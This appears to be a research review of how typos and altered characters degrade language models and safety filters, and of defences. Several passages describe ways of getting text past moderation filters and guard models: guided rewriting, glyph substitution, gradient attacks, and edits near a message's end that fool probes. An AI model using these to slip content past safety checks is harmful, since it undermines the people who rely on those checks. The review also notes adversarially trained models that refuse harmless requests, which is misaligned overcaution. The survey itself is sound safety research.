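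The results depend heavily on how researchers produce the typos. They may alter letters at random, imitate the errors people make when typing, or search for the errors that most harm the model's performance.

### Random typos

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight models on questions from six multiple-choice tests covering subjects such as science, logic and mathematics. A program gave each word a 50% chance of typos but left equations alone. The table shows average accuracy for six of the models.

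| Model | Clean text | With typos | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 |

Human annotators and a GPT-5 judge agreed that nearly all the altered questions still contained the information needed to answer them, but both could see the original wording, which makes garbled text easier to read. Deleting common function words lowered Claude's score by 4.6 points, slightly more than the typos did.

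Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found larger losses with far fewer typos. They altered one letter in 10% of the words, either replacing it with a neighbour on the keyboard or swapping it with the next letter. The models answered yes/no questions about a passage, questions about everyday physics and how a text continues, and school maths problems.

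| Model | Clean text | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Adding filler words such as "um" made almost no difference to the open models, so the longer prompts that typos produce probably don't explain the drop in accuracy.

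These results agree in direction, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In three separate experiments, Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems with keyboard errors in 10% of the words. It lost 5 points in one, 18 in another and 38 in the third. Each experiment used between 100 and 1,000 questions, and differences between the samples should not change the result that much.

In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), typos in 5% of the words reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge from 82.1% to 74.9%, but typos in 75% of the words reduced it only to 68.8%. The model could evidently still read most of the heavily misspelled questions.

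### Errors people make when typing

People tend to mistype by hitting neighbouring keys, and they swap letters mostly when their two hands get out of step. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program that imitates these errors on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It is more likely to alter long words, places errors towards the middle or end of a word, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It does not change numbers, whether they are digits or words such as "three". Human judges rated an average of 10 out of 15 English sentences with these errors as natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 with random errors.

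Zhao and colleagues then compared three sources of errors on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The table gives the model's accuracy on maths problems in English, German, French and Hindi.

| Share of words altered | Random errors | Edits from Wikipedia's history | Simulated typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 12.0% | 16.4% | 38.8% |

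At the highest error rate, the model solved three times as many problems with simulated typing errors as with random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because models' training text contains similar human errors. Protecting numbers from the simulated errors may also explain part of the gap, if the random errors sometimes changed numbers. The Wikipedia edits are not all typos, because some replace a word with one that means something else.

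The source of the errors mattered much less on other tasks. When the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, with errors in 10% of the words, its accuracy was between 55.8% and 57.7% for all three sources.

Most everyday prompts probably contain errors in well under 10% of their words, so ordinary users should see smaller losses than most of the figures above. With simulated errors in 10% of the words, the Qwen models' English scores fell by 5.6% of their original value. The Gemma models' scores rose by 2.0%, though that rise is presumably noise.

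### Typos chosen to do harm

An attacker can search for the typos that most reduce a model's accuracy. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this for reasoning problems in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*. Their algorithm picks important words in the question, samples typos for them, keeps the edit most likely to produce a wrong answer, and repeats. They ran it against open models, and the altered questions also notably reduced the accuracy of larger and closed models.

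Those models are now at least two years old. The 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 all used random typos, so they measure average losses. A search aimed at one of these models would probably find typos that do more harm.

### How a model recovers a misspelled word

A tokeniser might cut "expkains" into "exp", "k" and "ains". To understand the word, the model has to combine these pieces into something close to its usual representation of "explains". It can do this through attention, which lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens' vectors. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) cites work suggesting that the pieces of a word exchange information in the early layers, which rebuild a representation of the whole word.

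Zhu and colleagues found indirect evidence that models use the pieces in this way. Misspelled fragments attracted an unusually large share of a model's attention, and the model apparently needed them to work out what the text meant. When the researchers reduced the attention given to tokens with unusual vectors, Llama 3.1 8B did worse, by up to 31 points on maths problems.

Retokenisation tests this ability without any misspelling. The text stays the same, but the researcher splits it into other tokens in the model's vocabulary, so "cat" might become "c" and "at". *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models and 20 benchmarks. None of the models had trained on text split in this way. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

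| Model | Random finer cuts | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Splitting text into tokens in unusual ways sometimes improved results. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the tokens grouped the digits in threes from the right, as commas do. Its accuracy at describing what a piece of code does rose from 68.6% to 82.9% when each character was a separate token.

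Models can answer such text normally largely because of instruction tuning, the stage at which they learn to respond to requests. Before that stage, a model only continues text. When Zheng and colleagues gave an untuned model a recipe request cut into single characters, its reply began "I aam glade tio hear". The model had picked up the topic, but it seems to have treated the text as misspelled and continued in the same style. A tuned model has learned to write a fluent reply whatever the request looks like.

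Real typos can still make instruction-tuned models less accurate. Zhao and colleagues found that the accuracy of tuned Gemma models on maths problems fell from about 48% to 33% when 40% of the words had typos, and that tuned models often lost as much accuracy as untuned ones.

Jain, Day and Can compared the effects of retokenisation and typos inside OLMo 2 7B at different points in its training. They retokenised programming prompts or added typos to them, then measured how far the last token's vector moved in each layer. As training went on, both changes moved the vector less in every layer they examined except the last, where the shift grew. The model therefore comes to represent altered and clean prompts more similarly, but some difference remains. The last layer's result is hard to interpret because only a rescaling step separates it from the layer before.

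Typos can disrupt both the predictions and the internal activations of a weaker model. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, keyboard typos in 5% of characters raised GPT-2's average loss per token from 3.92 to 5.91, while replacing 5% of tokens at random raised it only to 4.81. Typos and random characters also left the internal activations less similar to those for clean text than any other change did. This comparison of activations is imperfect because a typo can add tokens, which shifts all later tokens out of alignment with the original.

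### Broken tokens or wrong letters?

The retokenisation results cast doubt on whether breaking words into fragments fully explains the harm typos do, though Zhu and colleagues argue that it is the main cause. Llama 3.1 8B lost 16 points on school maths problems when Zheng and colleagues retokenised the entire text into single characters. The same model lost 28 points on the same kind of problem in the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where only 10% of the words had swapped letters. The prompts and starting scores differed, but if fragmentation were the main cause, splitting every word should have done much more harm than splitting a few.

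Zhu and colleagues also gave Llama 3.3 70B maths problems containing the character errors that scanning software makes. These errors broke up the text more than swapped letters did, yet they lowered accuracy only from 95% to 91%, while swapped letters lowered it to 79%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the model being familiar with the fragments, since models will have seen plenty of badly scanned text. Fragments probably reduce accuracy most when they are unfamiliar and the letters no longer identify the word.

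Experiments with scrambled words suggest that a model needs little information about letter order. Sperduti and Moreo trained small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia articles with the inner letters of each word sorted alphabetically, so that "embedding" became "ebddeimng". On a set of language tasks, a model trained on this text scored 0.675, compared with 0.712 for one trained on normal text. With four times as much training, it reached 0.709. A model trained on words with all their letters sorted, including the first and last, stayed at 0.694 however long it trained.

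This shows that scrambled text keeps most of the information a model needs. But reading it is easier than reading typos, because each word was scrambled the same way every time and the model could learn the result as a new spelling. Sperduti and Moreo did not test current large models, but they cite a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which GPT-4 read heavily scrambled text well.

### Where recovery fails

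Misspellings confuse models most clearly when they change numbers. If "Tom has 24 apples" becomes "Tom has 42 aplpes", a reader can correct "aplpes" but can't tell that "42" should be "24". Zhu and colleagues swapped letters or digits in maths problems that four open models had previously solved. The models then got 77% of the problems wrong when the change affected a number and 33% when it did not. The researchers also tested problems with irrelevant sentences added. Misspelling the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for misspelling an equally long piece of irrelevant text.

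Changing a number in a maths problem makes it a different problem, not really a misspelled one, so a person would also give the "wrong" answer. Some of the accuracy lost on maths problems in this research therefore doesn't show that models read badly. But changed numbers can't explain all of the loss, because accuracy still fell when Zhao and colleagues left the numbers intact.

Models can misread misspelled short words and names for a similar reason. A small error may produce another real word, and then only the context can reveal the mistake. In Sperduti and Moreo's experiment, BERT was good on average at using context to choose the right word, but it did badly on some pairs. It chose correctly between "spectre" and "sceptre" in only 39% of the sentences that originally contained "spectre". In "I enquire, as I sit down on the floor beside him", it preferred "Enrique" to "enquire".

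In coding tasks, models can fail in a different way, by copying a prompt's errors into their answers. Romanou and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to complete short programs, and changing the words in the prompt made performance collapse almost completely. When the prompt had stray spaces inside its words, one answer contained "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". A computer can't run that line, but its logic is right, so the result is better evidence of copying than of poor comprehension.

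The effect of misspellings also depends on the language. The table shows the percentage change in the average scores of two model families when Zhao and colleagues put simulated typing errors in 10% of the words.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | −5.6% |
| German | −1.5% | −4.0% |
| French | −2.8% | −3.3% |
| Russian | −11.9% | −4.7% |
| Arabic | −9.7% | −5.5% |
| Hindi | −9.4% | −10.0% |
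| Bengali | −10.6% | −17.5% |

Misspellings tend to hurt performance more in languages with less training data, such as Bengali and Hindi. Russian is an exception. Models are trained on a great deal of it, yet Gemma's performance fell more in Russian than in any other language in the table. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the script also matters, since the models handle languages written in the Latin alphabet best.

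Korean combines letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, so one wrong letter changes a whole block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such errors reduced accuracy more than missing spaces did, even in Google's commercial model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the large open model Qwen3 235B.

Llama 3.3 70B's score on primary-school maths in Chinese fell from 94% to 64% when Zhu and colleagues replaced characters with their neighbours in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. This is weak evidence about typos, because people usually type Chinese by entering its pronunciation and so make different mistakes from these. The replacement character may also have another meaning.

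### Does a larger model solve the problem?

Typos usually reduce the performance of larger models less, but they still reduce it. Zhao and colleagues compared small, medium and large versions of three model families, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer. With typos in 10% of the words, the relative performance loss fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma to 3.7% for the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% for OLMo. For Qwen, it was 5.7% for both the smallest and largest models and 8.2% for the medium one.

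In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.3 points, or 21% of its correct answers, while Llama 3.1 70B lost 7.1 points, or 11%. Comparing only the points lost understates the benefit of size here, because the smaller model started from a much lower score.

A high score on clean text doesn't reliably predict robustness to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on working out what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%. Typos lowered the accuracy of its successor, Qwen2.5 7B, by only 1.3 points, but lowered Qwen2 7B's by nearly nine times as much. The two models are the same size, so the difference probably comes from their training. However, the test used only one random set of typos, and another might give a smaller gap.

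Compressing a model to save memory doesn't seem to make it more sensitive to misspellings. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of Llama 3 8B with 4 bits each and found that the compressed model answered trivia questions with typos about as well as the full version.

Step-by-step reasoning gives a model a chance to notice and correct an error, but the benefit so far is small. Romanou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos, missing function words and extra spaces fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points when it reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 lost more to keyboard errors with high reasoning than without reasoning, 14.7 points compared with 9.3. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but each figure comes from only 400 questions, so a difference of about five points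 could be chance.

GPT-5.4 is the newest leading model in these studies. They do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so how much accuracy those models lose to typos is unknown.

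## How well do current filters handle altered text?

Current filters make more mistakes on altered text that people can still read. Random character errors hardly affect some filters but lower others' scores on standard measures by ten points or more. Repeatedly rewriting a message until the filter's classification changes works much more often than adding random errors, and it needs no gradients.

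### Three types of filter

A small classifier only labels text, reading each message once and outputting a score. One example is LionGuard 2 (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which the Singapore government uses. Its classifier has only 0.85 million parameters, although it takes its input from a much larger OpenAI model that turns each text into an embedding. Developers can retrain the classifier in under two minutes.

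A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or reply is safe. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known family. Guard models usually have one to ten billion parameters and write their verdict as text, such as "unsafe".

A general large language model can also act as a moderator if someone gives it the rules in a prompt. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells filters, report in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that such moderators are typically 5 to 10 times slower than classifiers. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports a speed gap of about 100 times between a classifier with 395 million parameters and a guard model that reasons before it answers. A filter may have to check every message, so operators have a strong incentive to keep it small.

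### When the filter understands less than the reader

A small filter can miss a harmful message if it understands less of the text than the person or model receiving it. Improving the recipient's comprehension may widen this gap. A chatbot can't act on a garbled request it doesn't understand, but a better chatbot can understand the request and act on it while the same filter still misses it.

The mismatch can arise even when the filter uses the main model's own internal activations. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe, a very small classifier, to tell malicious requests from harmless ones using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message. They then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each message, such as hitting a neighbouring key, changing the final punctuation or adding a stray capital. With the probe set to wrongly flag 1% of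 harmless messages, the share of malicious messages it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. In a separate check on three models, a language model judged that the user's intent had survived in 94.6% of altered messages.

The probe fails because it reads the model's internal vector at the last token, where a nearby typo can have a large effect. A typo rotated the vector at the mistyped token by 43° to 56° on average, while the final vectors of two different prompts were typically 34.6° apart. The effect faded to less than 15% of its original size about ten tokens later, as the model processed the rest of the sentence. A typo in the middle of a long message therefore hardly affects the last token, but an error in the final word or punctuation mark does. David and colleagues placed several of their edits near the end, so the 12-point loss reflects a stress test and is not an estimate for everyday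 typing.

Unfamiliar content reduced accuracy more than typos did. When David and colleagues tested probes on a dataset they had left out of training, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%, even without typos.

### Random character errors

Two studies from 2025 measured how character errors affect complete filters. Both report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. A perfect score is 100.

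Tan and colleagues tested filters on Singaporean English, making five noisy copies of each text with random misspellings, changes of case and altered punctuation. LionGuard 2's F1 score fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while the score of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.0 to 52.2. The comparison favours LionGuard 2 because its developers built it for this kind of English. The previous version of LionGuard rose from 58.4 to 64.2, perhaps because the errors made it flag more texts, harmful or not, which can raise an F1 score when many of the texts are harmful.

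In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) compared all three types of filter on 900 Polish texts, mostly replies from language models. They made between 1 and 20 alterations to each text, including typos, missing accents and the errors that scanning software makes. The altered texts differed from the originals by an average of 54 single-character edits, so many were much messier than ordinary typing. The scores below are averages of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe texts.

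| Filter | Type | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on Polish safety data | Small classifier | 92.7 | 91.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on the same data | Guard model | 88.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | Guard model | 84.0 | 75.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard model | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | General model | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | General model | 81.0 | 74.1 |
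| GPT-4.1 | General model | 81.2 | 55.9 |

HerBERT, a Polish version of BERT, was the smallest model in the table and lost the fewest points. Llama Guard, trained on the same examples, lost 10.7 points, so the training data alone can't explain HerBERT's advantage. But HerBERT is a specialist, and it did much worse when Krasnodębska and colleagues translated the test into English.

A filter that called every text unsafe would score about 44, so GPT-4.1 lost most of its ability to tell safe text from unsafe text. This is odd, because the smaller version of the model lost only 7 points. Until someone repeats the test, the result is weak evidence about large models in general.

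The mismatch therefore depends on more than model size. A small filter trained for one language and one task can handle misspellings better than a far more capable general model. But these misspellings were random, and the earlier experiments with BERT showed that a model can do well against random misspellings and badly against someone who tries many of them to find one that works.

### Chinese characters that people can still read

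Many Chinese characters consist of simpler parts. A writer can alter text by putting the parts side by side, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口, or by replacing them with similar-looking symbols from another script. English has no close equivalent. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as moderators of such text. Some of the models also received the text as an image.

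Two annotators who saw 572 altered characters without any context identified the original 99.13% of the time. The rate at which the models missed harmful texts, however, rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the rate at which they wrongly flagged acceptable ones rose by 4.7 points.

Symbols from other scripts were especially hard for the models when the input was text instead of an image. Yet the annotators identified every one of these symbols, and they preferred this style to separated parts in 148 of 200 comparisons. Text that people read easily can therefore be the hardest for a model, presumably because the model receives a code unrelated to the familiar shape a person sees.

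The location of the changes also mattered. Altering the words that made a text harmful, such as an insult or the name of its target, hurt the filters' performance more than altering the surrounding words, and altering both hurt it most.

After the texts were altered, the models still correctly classified only 75.7% of those they had got right originally. Their overall accuracy fell by just 5.0 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. Altered characters seem to make moderation more erratic as well as more lenient. Some of the labels are debatable, since two people labelled the texts independently and often disagreed before settling on a final answer.

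### Gradient attacks on toxicity classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, used gradients to attack toxicity filters, mainly to test a defence that switches off parts of the model. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Their attack shifts the embeddings with PGD steps, then replaces them with real tokens, using a language model to suggest words. In one example, a filter classified the insult "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" as non-toxic after the attack replaced "observations" with "terms".

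| Classifier | Training data | Attack success rate on 7,400 texts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Jigsaw | 67.9% |
| RoBERTa | Jigsaw | 32.6% |
| BERT | ToxiGen | 69.1% |
| RoBERTa | ToxiGen | 60.8% |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also report that the attack reduced accuracy to almost zero, but they measured accuracy only on altered texts that had already fooled the classifier. The success rates are more informative, but they can also mislead. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic, so at least 88% of the successes against BERT on Jigsaw must have made a harmless comment look toxic, which doesn't help someone trying to get abuse past a filter.

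Furniturewala and Zubiaga then attacked Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen examples (80.45%). They shifted the embeddings of the examples, so the altered inputs were not text that anyone could type.

The 80.45% success rate may also overstate how many correct answers the attack reversed. Without any attack, Llama Guard 2 was right on only 69.2% of a separate sample of ToxiGen statements. If its accuracy on the 2,000 examples was similar, the counted successes must include some examples it got wrong before the attack.

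Attacks built on BERT and RoBERTa rarely transferred to Llama Guard 2. Of the altered texts that had fooled the original classifier, only 1.8% to 3.1% of the Jigsaw comments and 8.3% to 14.6% of the ToxiGen statements changed Llama Guard 2's answer from correct to wrong. The rate was higher, at 19% to 42%, for toxic texts alone, which are the ones that matter for evasion. The Jigsaw results are weak evidence either way, because Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before they were altered, and its safety categories don't cover ordinary rudeness.

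The direct attack used embeddings and the transferred examples used real words. Because the two tests also differ in what the attacker could submit, we can't attribute the whole gap between 80.45% and these transfer rates to the attacker's access to the model.

### Ten guard models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts Young wrote. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, with 56.2% on the public prompts and 49.7% on the new ones.

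These figures don't measure the effect of misspellings, because Young's categories include no character-level changes and most of the new prompts present a request as research, business or a personal emergency. They do show how much a filter's score can depend on familiar examples. Young suggests that some guard models may have trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts could simply be harder.

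The comparison between old and new prompts is also uneven, because more than a third of the public prompts were harmless, whereas Young expected a refusal for 135 of the 145 new ones. Some of the new prompts are questionable as tests of safety. One is a request for a shop to accept a late return because the customer's grandmother has died, which a guard model could reasonably call safe. The small number of new prompts gives a margin of error of about 8 points, far too small to explain a fall of 57.

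Larger guard models weren't reliably better. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma scored 62.4%, while the 9-billion-parameter version scored 54.7%, and Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern. For some models, accuracy depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. The smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven prompt templates, a larger difference than character errors made for most filters in the Polish test. Two guard models also sometimes answered a prompt instead of judging it, which a small classifier can't do because it outputs only scores.

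### General models classifying spam and hate speech

Another study from November 2025, *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues), suggests that small, unguided edits no longer have much effect on capable language models. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to identify spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. They compared an existing attack, which follows fixed instructions to make edits such as typos and synonym swaps, with their own, in which language models rewrite a text and use the classifier's answers to guide the next attempt. Neither attack uses gradients. The table gives the success rates on texts that the classifier had originally labelled correctly.

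| Task | GPT-4o, fixed edits | GPT-4o, guided rewriting | Llama 3 70B, fixed edits | Llama 3 70B, guided rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 1.0% | 51.5% | 0% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 0% | 47.4% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 75.0% | 0% | 86.0% |
| Fake news | 1.2% | 65.5% | 0% | 100% |

The table has no separate rate for misspellings because the fixed edits include several kinds of change. But none of the rates exceeds 1.2%, so the typos probably did little harm.

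The success rates for guided rewriting are harder to interpret, because a rewritten comment that is no longer hateful isn't an adversarial example. Sultana and colleagues read the rewrites and found that the hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive than the originals. Rewritten spam often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers, and some of the fake news contained invented scenarios. The language model that judged whether each rewrite was similar enough to the original missed some of these changes.

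Other classifiers misclassified the rewrites 68% to 100% of the time, far more often than Llama Guard 2 misclassified the altered texts from BERT and RoBERTa. Softer wording could also explain this, since any classifier should label a text harmless once it has lost its offensive content.

Newer work on evasion supports the same conclusion. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) reports success rates of up to 73% for readable rewrites against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

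### Perspective is closing

Perspective, the Google service that gave much lower toxicity scores to misspelled insults in 2017, is in its last month. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's final day and offers no help with moving to another service. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

Perspective's closure affects researchers as well as websites. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it, so scores from different years aren't comparable. The paper cites a 2023 study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version and found that 49% fewer were labelled toxic.

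The 2017 scores describe only one early version of Perspective. After December, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to repeat the experiment. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but researchers can't use them to determine how the model would have scored a new misspelling.

### Do gradients add much to trial and error?

Gradients probably add little for someone who can only type text into a filter. Commercial filters don't reveal them, and the transfer results suggest that gradients from a smaller substitute model are an unreliable replacement. The filter's own outputs are a more direct guide. Charmer used only a model's outputs to find misspellings that misled BERT. Guided rewriting also used only outputs, and it changed far more decisions than fixed edits did, even allowing for texts that the rewriting softened.

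Gradients are more useful to people who have a filter's weights, including its developers. Using gradients can reduce the number of edits or queries needed to fool a filter, as HotFlip did on an older toxicity classifier, and can expose weaknesses that random tests miss. But a high success rate for attacks on embeddings is a poor measure of the risk from readable text.

A direct test would compare misspellings chosen by gradient with those chosen by trial and error, on the same current guard model and with the same limits on edits and queries. People would check that the altered text kept its meaning. None of these studies ran such a test, so the case against gradients comes from comparisons between different attacks, filters and kinds of text.

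## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Correcting the spelling of a text before filtering it has worked better against small typos than training the filter on altered text. Both methods can lower accuracy on ordinary text, raise false alarms or add delay, as can trying to detect altered text or switching off the parts of a model that an attack exploits. Few researchers have tested their defence against an attacker who knew about it.

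### Training on FGSM images

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this by replacing the usual loss with a weighted average of two losses:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term is the loss on the clean image and the second is the loss on its FGSM version. With α set to 0.5, the two count equally. The program computes new FGSM images throughout training because the changes that fool the model differ as its weights are updated.

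On MNIST, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

The error rate on clean images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network later reached 0.78%. The method roughly doubles the computation needed for training but doesn't slow the network down afterwards. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it with FGSM images computed from the defended network itself. This gave the attacker full access but only one step, so PGD, which takes several, would have been a harder test.

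### Training with noise in the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, adapted the method to text by shifting word embeddings. They scaled the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its signs:

r = ε · g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the embeddings in the text, and ‖g‖ is its Euclidean length. For the three-pixel gradient used earlier, (0.5, −2, 0.1), an ε of 0.1 gives changes of about +0.024, −0.097 and +0.005, whereas FGSM would change each number by 0.1. A model could make such small changes ineffective by learning very large embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues kept the embeddings at a standard scale.

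"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" adds gradient-based noise to word embeddings during training. The aim was to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to defend against attackers, who can submit text but can't shift its embeddings. On IMDB film reviews, a variant that also learns from unlabelled reviews cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Every version with gradient-based noise did better than every version with random noise.

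Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested embedding noise as a defence. They adapted it to their character-level news classifier and compared it with training on real letter changes, chosen either at random or by HotFlip.

| Training | Error rate on clean text | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random letter changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% |
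| With HotFlip's letter changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's letter changes gave the best results on both measures, but the attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the stories. Ebrahimi and colleagues considered this unacceptable and attributed it to the difference between the training and test attacks. To save time, the training program computed one gradient per story and changed 20% of the characters at once, whereas the test attacker used beam search. The experiment covered only substitutions, because insertions and deletions take much longer to generate. It also used only English news, so it did not test dialect or other languages.

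### Why shifted embeddings cover typos poorly

Embedding noise teaches a model to give the same answer anywhere within a small distance of the correctly spelled text, but a typo can land well outside that region. In the character-level news classifier, for example, "loral" was closer to "moral" than to "local". Raising ε might bring more typos into the region, but it might also bring in other words, which would teach the model to treat words with different meanings as the same.

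The gradient also shifts the embedding in whichever direction most increases the model's loss, and there may be no misspelling in that direction. In models that read tokens, a typo can replace one embedding with three, and shifting a single embedding can't reproduce that change.

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in more recent models. Training on altered text made the models more robust to attacks, while training on shifted embeddings did more to improve their accuracy on new, unaltered text.

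### Embedding shifts in safety training

Despite this weakness, researchers now use embedding shifts to train large language models to refuse harmful requests, mainly to save computation. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), early methods searched for real tokens during training, which took a great deal of computation.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) shift the embeddings of a harmful prompt in ten signed gradient steps to make a harmful reply more likely. They then train the model to refuse the shifted prompt. In one version, they also train it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. Each attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that searches for real tokens. The whole training takes at least 299 times less computation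 than R2D2.

The protection carried over to attacks made of real text. One such attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewriting a harmful prompt in ordinary language. It succeeded 10% of the time against a model trained with embedding shifts and 40% of the time against one trained with R2D2, although the test had only 40 prompts. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the training on another model without the shifts, its robustness didn't improve, so the shifts contributed to the protection. A single-step version, which is close to FGSM, was about as robust as the ten-step version but slightly worse at other tasks.

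Adversarial training somewhat reduces a model's general ability and can make it refuse harmless requests. The harmful prompts in the training data were mostly commands, and some trained models learned to refuse commands in general. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied with a politely worded request for one. It also answered harmful requests if they were polite.

Researchers are still working out why training on embedding shifts that match no real text should protect a model against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a much simplified model and derives a limit on how badly an attack on its original input can affect it. Larger shifts in training make the limit tighter. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some real-token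 attacks to the embedding shifts and takes about as long to run as training with the shifts alone.

The newest results are less favourable to embedding shifts. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested training with them as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system reads. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in six ways, varying where the shifted embeddings went and how many steps the attack took. Injections then succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on simple text attacks. In the worst case, the model's score on a difficult knowledge test was 25.9%, down from 46.5% before training.

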